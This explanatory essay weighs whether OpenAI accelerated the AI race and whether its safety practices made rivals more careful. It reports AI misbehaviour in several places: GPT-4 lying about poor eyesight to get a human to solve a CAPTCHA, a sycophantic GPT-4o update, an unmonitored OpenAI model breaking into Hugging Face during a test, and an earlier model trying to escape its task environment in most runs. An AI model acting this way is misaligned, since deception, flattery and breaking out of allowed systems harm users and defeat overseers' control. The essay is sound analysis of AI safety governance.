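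The same test applies to ChatGPT's release. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks later and would probably have alerted the public anyway, so *a* is about 15 weeks. If *b* is one to four weeks, as Christiano guesses, the release added 11 to 14 weeks of warning and was worthwhile if *v* is above about 1.1 to 1.4. If *b* is 8 to 16 weeks, as Habryka guesses, the release added at most seven weeks and possibly none. Even with seven, it was worthwhile only if *v* is above 2.1. Whether the release helped can therefore depend on a difference of a few weeks in estimates of AGI's date.

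There is some evidence that v was high in the early years. Christiano had hoped to go beyond RLHF to methods such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He expected these methods to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Other people on LessWrong argued that most safety research from before language models had been a dead end, because it assumed that AI would behave like a program relentlessly pursuing one goal. If they were right, the years that OpenAI cut from the period before language models were worth little.

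The commenter who had guessed three to seven years replied that language models are so useful that they drive the development of AGI, which therefore follows them after a fairly predictable interval. If he is right, *a* and *b* are about equal, and v doesn't matter. The history of GPT-3 partly supports him. DeepMind caught up within seven months, so hardware had not been the main obstacle. But since 2023, companies have been competing for scarce chips, and a company gains less from having an idea early if it has to wait for the chips to use it. On this evidence, *b* is probably well above zero but smaller than *a*.

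### The compute overhang

OpenAI made a version of this trade its official strategy in February 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to come soon and be followed by a slow "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. One reason was that an early AGI would leave less of a compute overhang.

If AI research starts late, a company that suddenly sees how to build AGI could multiply its spending on one model very quickly, because it had been spending so little. Christiano would much rather the first models capable of transforming the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. If no company could afford more than $100 billion, spending could then grow at most tenfold from $10 billion, compared with a hundredfold from $1 billion.

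Alexander described a related argument about better training methods. If human researchers have already found most of the easy improvements, an AI somewhat smarter than people would need more computers to become much smarter. Buying them takes time, and other people would notice. If the easy improvements have not been found, the AI could find them itself and improve rapidly on the computers it already has.

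Before GPT-4 came out, Christiano looked back on the overhang argument, which he had often heard at OpenAI. He thought the effect was real and had probably done more good than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. But he thought the argument was wrong overall, because faster progress had also given the safety field less time to grow, which mattered more. He suspected that people at OpenAI believed the argument partly because they wanted to. His verdict carries some weight because he had worked at OpenAI and thought its critics exaggerated the harm it had done.

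Using up spare computing power also creates demand for more, and the AI boom has led companies to build far more data centres and chips than they otherwise would have. Companies are using this extra capacity, so it is not an overhang, but it brings AGI closer. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, the case for using up the overhang early also requires that the supply of chips or money not jump suddenly later on, and that a slower takeoff add more safety than is lost by having less time before it. The paper also notes that a ban on large training runs would create an overhang, so the argument counts against badly designed pauses as much as it supports speed.

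### Gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also argued that releasing a series of steadily better models is safer than releasing one very powerful model without warning. Gradual releases would give people and governments time to understand and regulate the technology, and would let OpenAI learn from its mistakes while they were still small. The company acknowledged that the balance could shift if its releases were "accelerating an unsafe race", in which case it would significantly change its plans.

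Alexander objected that this reasoning does not support moving fast. A company that wanted society to adapt would release a model, then wait until people had adjusted and safety researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch the new Bing in February, and GPT-4 was due to follow. He accepted that this was better than building everything in secret, but thought OpenAI had ignored many better plans.

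His objection depends on the difference between building a model and releasing it. GPT-4 existed by August 2022, and releasing it gave outsiders more warning than keeping it secret would have. The argument for gradual release supports publishing a model a company already has, but not training the next one sooner, which uses up time whether or not outsiders can see the model. The argument is also weaker if a release makes rivals train their models faster, as Google's reaction to ChatGPT suggests it can.

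Having real systems to study probably also became less valuable as models improved. Safety researchers told Alexander that existing models already gave them plenty of work. One said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was hardly anything worth experimenting on, but no longer did. On that view, bringing GPT-2 and GPT-3 forward is much easier to justify than hurrying GPT-4.

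### Early warning

Some people hope that a frightening but limited accident will persuade governments and companies to take AI seriously. Alexander called this the fire-alarm argument. Such an accident would be more useful five years before the real danger than five months before it, so faster progress now might help if it lengthens the time between the accident and the danger.

The safety researcher Andrew Critch defended OpenAI on similar grounds in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He thought the company had reduced the risk of catastrophe on balance, mainly by releasing useful but visibly fallible products that let people discuss AI in concrete terms and begin to confront its risks. He criticized Microsoft much more harshly. One reader replied that Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had chosen it as a partner, and that this had been fairly predictable.

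Another reply to Critch was that a release can have good consequences without being better than what would have happened otherwise. If Google had released a strong chatbot six months later, it might have alarmed the public just as much, and at the same stage of AI's development. OpenAI would then have sped up the race without giving the public any extra warning. The reader who passed on this argument found it persuasive but saw a possible exception. Slower releases might have let people get used to each small improvement, whereas ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 came so close together that they shocked the public.

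The timing is consistent with that idea. The open letter calling for a six-month pause appeared about a week after GPT-4, when all three products were less than four months old. But Alexander was sceptical about what would happen after the alarm. The trade works only if companies become careful when the danger grows and governments respond sensibly, and an early warning does little good if nobody acts on it. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary was ruling out a pause.

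## Whether OpenAI made its rivals more careful

Some people who accept that OpenAI sped up the race still defend it, because they think it made the race safer. Holden Karnofsky made this case in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress was bad in itself, because it left less time to prepare. But he said OpenAI had also "set some important precedents" and probably cared more about the dangers of advanced AI than whatever company would have taken its place. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and he sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. His wife is Anthropic's president, which gave him a financial interest in both companies.

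His defence works only if three things are true. OpenAI must have started practices that an ordinary commercial race would have lacked. Rivals must have adopted them because of OpenAI, when customers, staff or governments would not have pushed them to anyway. And companies must keep to the practices even when they take extra time or money, because being careful only when it is easy does little for the safety margin.

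The answer also depends on who would have led the field without OpenAI. In 2022 that would probably have been Google, which was keeping its chatbots private when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Who started the main safety practices

| Practice | Early example | Later examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Anthropic, 2022; Meta, 2023 |
| Staged release | OpenAI (GPT-2), 2019 | Meta (OPT), 2022; Anthropic (Mythos), 2026 |
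| Publishing a model's limits and risks | Google researchers, 2018 | OpenAI (GPT-4) and Anthropic (Claude 2), 2023 |
| Red-teaming language models | DeepMind, February 2022 | Anthropic, August 2022; OpenAI (GPT-4), March 2023 |
| Outside tests for dangerous abilities | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022–23 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
| Written danger thresholds | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta, February 2025 |
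| Warning that AI could end humanity | Shane Legg of DeepMind, 2011; Altman, February 2015 | Joint statement, May 2023 |

OpenAI's strongest claim to having made its rivals more careful is its work on training with human feedback. In its 2017 experiments with DeepMind, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after people had compared about 900 pairs of short video clips. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That result explains why every competitor adopted the method. Because the method made chatbots more useful as well as more polite, its spread is weak evidence of how much the competitors cared about safety.

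Fewer companies copied the staged release that OpenAI tried with GPT-2. Meta gave the full OPT model only to researchers who applied for it, and Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026 to a handful of trusted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Both companies had their own good reasons for limiting access, and OpenAI had meanwhile released ChatGPT to everyone at once.

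Two other practices began at or near Google. At Google, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails. More than a year before GPT-4, DeepMind published research on red-teaming language models, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI expanded both practices. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4, and its system card was much longer and more candid about risks than the usual model card. But Google did not reliably support this kind of work. Mitchell and Gebru had both left by early 2021, after a bitter dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

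The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, ran the earliest outside tests for dangerous abilities. Its staff checked whether GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves, acquire money and avoid being shut down. They concluded that GPT-4 could not yet do this effectively, although in one exercise it persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight.

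In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists this exercise among several ways for laboratories to cooperate, along with sharing accident reports and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead thinks fear of competition law may discourage such cooperation, since an agreement between rivals to delay a product can look like a cartel. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members have agreed to share some safety information, but little is public about how the sharing works.

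Before OpenAI existed, Altman and Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had both talked about the risk of extinction from AI. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, and Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. ChatGPT had probably made politicians more willing to listen, and Altman had testified to the US Senate two weeks earlier. But without OpenAI, Hassabis and Legg would still have held these views and run an important laboratory. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the concern.

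### Thresholds and who copied them

A safety framework sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company must do before going further. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

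Anthropic's policy set levels of protection called AI Safety Levels. If a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, Anthropic needed stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed three months later. OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. With safeguards in place, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. Both companies had rules for releasing models and for stopping development, but Anthropic's thresholds triggered specific protections, while OpenAI's limited the risk that remained after whatever protections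 it had chosen.

Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for this. It had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight months. The timing fits Anthropic's account, but METR, the testing group that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, had been promoting the idea to several companies with Karnofsky's help, so OpenAI may not have got it from Anthropic.

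Governments also had a lot to do with it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month. California, New York and the European Union have since written similar requirements into law or official codes of practice, drawing partly on the companies' documents.

The practice therefore spread quickly, but OpenAI was following Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Defenders can credit OpenAI with bringing those people together. By the same argument, OpenAI is partly responsible for the extra competition from Anthropic.

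OpenAI also seems to have borrowed from Anthropic more recently. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compared this to the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude.

### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made its most expensive safety promise in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to solve the main technical problems within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had "secured to date".

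Those last words made the promise much smaller than it sounded. The compute used for the largest training runs was then growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total compute grew at the same rate, from 1 unit in the first year to 4.2, 17.6 and 74 in the next three, it would total about 97 units over the four years. Reserving 20 percent of the original unit each year would use 0.8 units, less than 1 percent of that total.

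The team apparently did not get even that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, although the team had asked for much less than 20 percent. Leike resigned that month, within hours of Sutskever. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

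Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, less than two weeks later, but he had made his criticism before that, and it matches the anonymous accounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune in August that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Some of those who left took their expertise to Anthropic, where it may have done just as much good, but this was not a case of OpenAI making a rival more careful by its example.

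### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer. The Washington Post reported that in May 2024 OpenAI gave the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework about a week to test GPT-4o. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups were getting only days to test new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

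OpenAI answered that it had automated many of its tests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also explained that the company could now improve reasoning models often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up with a faster schedule. This is reasonable, since a small update to a model the company has already studied should need less testing than a new model. The Decoder noted, however, that the new framework appeared soon after the reports of shortened reviews.

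That same month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. An employee had boasted that it was the fastest update yet to that line of models. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. It had released the update anyway because early user ratings were good and its faster, automated tests had missed the problem.

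Google was also getting less careful about publishing safety reports. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report for several weeks, and the first version contained little detail. Critics noticed because they had come to expect such a report, which suggests that a norm existed but was too weak to make Google delay the release.

### Promises that depend on competitors

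The 2025 framework also added a clause saying that OpenAI might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

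OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions on these matters, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a separate decision to remove persuasion from the framework.

The clause makes sense for a single company, since there may be little benefit in withholding a dangerous ability that anyone can already get elsewhere. But when several companies have such clauses, one careless developer can give all the others a reason to lower their standards. Each new competitor near the front of the race makes a careless one more likely. So if OpenAI helped bring in more competitors, it also made its own clause more likely to apply.

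Anthropic had this kind of exception before OpenAI did, and may have set the precedent for it. Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's exception to a footnote in its original policy, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI added its clause, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

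Even then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The company's view, that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in front, was one reason among several:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high either. This made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act.
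- The US government had given priority to competitiveness and economic growth, and federal discussion of AI safety had made little progress.
- Some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that the strongest standard for protecting a model's weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force a very expensive pause. Williams and Freund call this a perverse incentive. They were unhappy with the change at first, but came to think an honest statement was better than a promise the company would not keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was more concerned about whether Anthropic had broken its word.

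Anthropic used to start with strict requirements for future models, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker requirements and promises to strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This matters because if every company waits for its rivals to act first, none will strengthen its requirements.

Anthropic kept the filters that the policy had pushed it to develop, which block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and which it switched on in May 2025. Other companies have introduced similar filters for biological weapons. These filters are the best evidence that frameworks do some good, because the frameworks got companies to build a safeguard that was practical for one developer to adopt on its own. Anthropic also promised to make a serious effort to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost was similar, and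 to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. OpenAI's framework led it to pause work on its upcoming Astra model in August 2026, after it found that the model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### An independent comparison

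The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the best available comparison of how careful the companies are. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against unsafe AI, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as zero.

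| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | D+ | Former OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | Non-profit founded to build safe AGI |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | Founded to build AGI, later merged with Google Brain |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C− | F | Social media company |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D− | F | Chinese university research group |
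| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D− | F | Chinese e-commerce company |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | Founded by Musk |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | Chinese hedge fund |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | Former DeepMind and Meta researchers |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and its research on the problem. Even the leaders did badly in this area, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

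The three companies whose founders set out to build AGI safely average 2.32, and the other six average 0.75. This large gap supports the view that a race without such companies would be less careful. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI itself made its rivals more careful. Google DeepMind's score is closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's, but DeepMind's founders were worried about AGI five years before OpenAI existed. Without OpenAI, there would probably still have been at least one leading company with DeepMind's safety habits. And if OpenAI's example had made its rivals careful, the companies that joined the race after ChatGPT would probably have followed it more closely.

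xAI is awkward for the defence in another way. Musk co-founded OpenAI because he feared careless AI, yet the reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at his own company, which fell from fourth place to seventh in half a year. A founder's fear of AI does not guarantee a careful company.

The panel judged mainly what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would get poor grades. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. The Chinese companies work under government rules that partly replace voluntary documents, although the institute gave the reviewers background on those rules. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify.

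The reviewers also thought companies were becoming less reliable. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and one blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". That puts too much blame on Anthropic's 2026 decision, since OpenAI had introduced its clause ten months earlier. The reviewers credited OpenAI with the broadest range of tests, but OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished only after many of its own staff were already using the model.

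That gap mattered in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The institute had already stopped collecting evidence by then. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI paused some training and introduced a system that checks every token its most capable models produce in training and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The checks add about 20 percent to the compute needed. Three years after promising a fifth of its compute to safety research, OpenAI was using a similar proportion on some of its most important work, but for monitoring rather than research, and only after an accident.

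### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

In 2017 Open Philanthropy tested the idea that careful people can make a laboratory safer from inside. It gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, about a fifth of what OpenAI says it raised as a non-profit. It mainly wanted a close relationship with OpenAI and a seat on the board, which Karnofsky took. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

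In a 2023 online discussion, one defender of the grant called it probably the best Open Philanthropy had made, because a small sum had bought influence over a very important company and led it to emphasize safety research more. A critic replied that he had left out the main risk, that the grant had sped up the race. The defender answered that the grant was well worth it if it made the race 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on safety. The critic thought even a 0.1 percent speed-up might outweigh that benefit, though he was very unsure.

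The defender conceded that the true speed-up was probably far greater than 0.001 percent. He thought the money mattered little, but that people who joined OpenAI out of concern about AI's long-term effects had together brought AI forward by six months to three years. The grant had encouraged some of them by seeming to endorse the company, though most would have gone anyway. If the endorsement accounts for 5 percent of that effect, the grant brought AI forward by between nine days and eight weeks, about as much as Christiano and Habryka guessed the release of ChatGPT did. On the defender's figures, the grant would need to have improved safety quite a lot to make up for this.

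There is little sign that it did. While Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI published its Charter, but it also created its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's first billion dollars. Nobody outside the boardroom knows what he changed or prevented. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board after he left in 2021, but by her account the outside directors had no warning of ChatGPT's release. When they used their strongest power and dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

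In July 2023, another participant in the discussion cited OpenAI's new 20 percent pledge as evidence that the grant had paid off, but OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year later.

OpenAI is now trying something similar, partly because its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general required the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, to appoint another director who does not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation chose Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, called this the bare minimum, since only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the company in that sense. Christiano knows more about the technical side of AI safety than almost any director before him, and he has already called the release of ChatGPT a destructive decision, but he has only one vote.

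## OpenAI's promises and attempts to slow down

OpenAI's defenders can also argue that its speed today matters less than what it does once AI becomes dangerous. On this view, a careful laboratory should race while the stakes are low so that it is ahead and able to slow down when they are high. OpenAI made promises along these lines in 2018 and 2023. In 2026 it twice stopped training some of its most capable models, which now provides some evidence of how it behaves when slowing down puts it at a disadvantage.

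### Racing now to slow down later

Alexander set out the argument for slowing down later rather than now in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, though he was guessing at OpenAI's reasoning. Safety researchers learn more from capable systems than from weak ones, so a year of research just before dangerous AI arrives is worth more than a year today. A careful laboratory two years ahead of careless rivals can stop for two years before they catch up, but only once. Stopping now would give researchers two more years to study how to keep chatbots from using bad language, while stopping when AI is almost able to invent terrible weapons would give them two more years to study how to prevent that. On this reasoning, the laboratory should keep going at full speed until AI reaches that point.

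Suppose that the laboratory's lead is *L* months now and will be *R* months when the danger is near. Let *p* be the chance that it will really spend that lead on safety, and *w* the value of a month of research then compared with a month now. Saving the lead is better than spending it now only if

p × w × R > L

| Lead now (L) | Lead left later (R) | Chance of spending it on safety (p) | Saving the lead is better if w is above |
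|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 100% | 1 |
| 24 months | 12 months | 50% | 4 |
| 12 months | 2 months | 100% | 6 |
| 12 months | 2 months | 50% | 12 |

The numbers are invented, but the last two rows resemble a real change. GPT-4 led for a year, and leading models since then have typically stayed in front for about seven weeks. The formula also favors the argument, because it ignores the time that racing uses up in the meantime.

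Alexander's main objection was that nobody had kept such a lead. DeepMind thought it was building one, and OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought it had one, but within months other companies had similar language models and image generators, so, he argued, its research had only "moved everyone forward together". He exaggerated how quickly this happened, since Meta took almost two years to copy GPT-3. OpenAI stayed in first place for most of the next three years, but a lead of a few weeks is too short to give safety researchers two years to work.

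Another difficulty is that every laboratory can think of itself as the careful one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust it with safety, and by 2023 they were planning to take the lead themselves. If two laboratories both follow the argument, each races to stay ahead of the other, and neither gets far enough ahead to slow down.

The leader must also recognise the right moment to stop and be willing to lose money by stopping. Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to become responsible once climate change is a real threat. Such a company would be tempted to wait for final proof that never comes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (April 2026) described a note in which OpenAI presented its lead in computing power as a key advantage over a rival that was gaining ground. Any company would say this to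 its investors, but people who have paid for a lead will probably want the company to make money from it.

### Applying the stop-and-assist clause

The stop-and-assist clause in the 2018 Charter applies when somebody else is ahead of OpenAI. It fits with Brockman's statement about OpenAI's mission that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes in arguing against the company's restructuring.

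Alexander called the clause a great start, but asked who would decide what counts as AGI, whether a project has a better-than-even chance, and which projects are "value-aligned". The clause left this open, so in practice OpenAI would be the judge, and deciding that another project qualified would mean giving up its own attempt to build AGI. He suggested that OpenAI publish firmer plans in advance, perhaps with outside experts, so that nobody could change the criteria later.

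The condition about probability also works badly in a close race. Suppose three laboratories each have a 30 percent chance of being the first to build AGI within two years. There is a 90 percent chance that one of them will do it, but none has a better-than-even chance, so the clause applies to none of them. If "success" means building AGI at all, then all three, including OpenAI, might pass 50 percent together, and no project would stand out as the one to help. The clause makes sense only when one project is well ahead, and OpenAI has helped to make that less likely.

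In 2026 Anthropic was the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. It got the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and in June its newest model narrowly beat OpenAI's best. By September, Axios reported, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were talking openly about the arrival of AGI. But they were referring to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI could answer that it was the company closest to AGI.

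OpenAI could also question whether Anthropic is safe enough to deserve help. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. By that standard, OpenAI could reasonably refuse to stand aside for Anthropic, but no other laboratory would qualify either, so the promise would never take effect.

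OpenAI has not treated the clause as triggered, and its recent statements suggest it is moving away from it. In April 2026 Altman published five principles for OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, he acknowledged that the company might have to work with governments and other AGI projects on safety problems before going further, but he reserved the right to change course. Such temporary cooperation is a much smaller commitment than giving up the race to help a competitor. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* found a similar shift throughout the document, from commitments that bound OpenAI to suggestions for everyone. In November OpenAI wrote that it wanted an industry "in which many companies can succeed", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, which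 is hard to reconcile with a promise to support a single project.

The clause had some legal backing before OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The operating agreement of its for-profit company put the Charter's principles ahead of any duty to make a profit, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. The non-profit still controls the for-profit's successor, but invoking the clause would require the non-profit's directors, most of whom also sit on the successor's board, to decide that a competitor should win.

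Under another agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI built AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who traced the wording over the years, concluded that this condition appeared to end on 27 April 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake, seem to have preferred dropping the condition to relying on it.

### The call for a pause in 2023

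In February 2023, in the statement Alexander was criticising, OpenAI wrote that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast they increased their compute. The open letter of March 2023 quoted this passage and said that point had come. It called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months, at all laboratories, in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to Contrary Research, an investment research group, its signatories thought the companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control.

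Altman did not agree to a pause. At an MIT event in April, he said the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within the next six months. In November he told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on it.

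If he was telling the truth, OpenAI did roughly what the letter asked while refusing to promise it. This did little to slow the race, because nobody outside the company could check, Google spent the same months building Gemini, and OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 and the products based on it. A promise might have achieved more, because rivals afraid of GPT-5 would have had less reason to hurry.

OpenAI also had its longest lead at this time, which it could have used to slow down. Someone who accepted the argument for racing first would say it was right to save that lead for later, but OpenAI has not had one as long since.

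### August 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after its models attacked Hugging Face and four other services in July and its own tests turned up a warning sign. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its best models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then restored this access in stages.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, which had no part in the attack, might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The company said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of that model's cyberattack capabilities.

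Eleven days later OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But its post named the attack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent, and OpenAI later wrote that it had paused after the incident to strengthen its training systems.

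Anthropic, by contrast, had said on 14 August that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also broken into outside systems during tests, but without escaping containment, because Anthropic had mistakenly given them internet access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast between the companies a "script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious one in public, and noted that neither was actually stopping.

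Both were also preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to keep going. But OpenAI also had a reason to slow down. Several of its safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without a pause.

By then all the leading companies preferred to talk about "pacing", and they had signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. Helen Toner, who approved of OpenAI's pause, argued that pacing meant giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they chose to or had to, rather than a fixed delay. This definition is sensible, but it lets each company decide how much time is enough.

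The delay was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, formally rated Astra critical on 1 September, and began releasing it two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. The delay produced some results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of harmful cybersecurity requests designed to get round safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself and did not say how much of the improvement came from work done during the delay.

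### Pachocki, Amodei and Altman

On 6 September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in his essay "An Alien Mind" against scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until laboratories had shared safety standards. He also wanted the companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and government agencies enforcing them.

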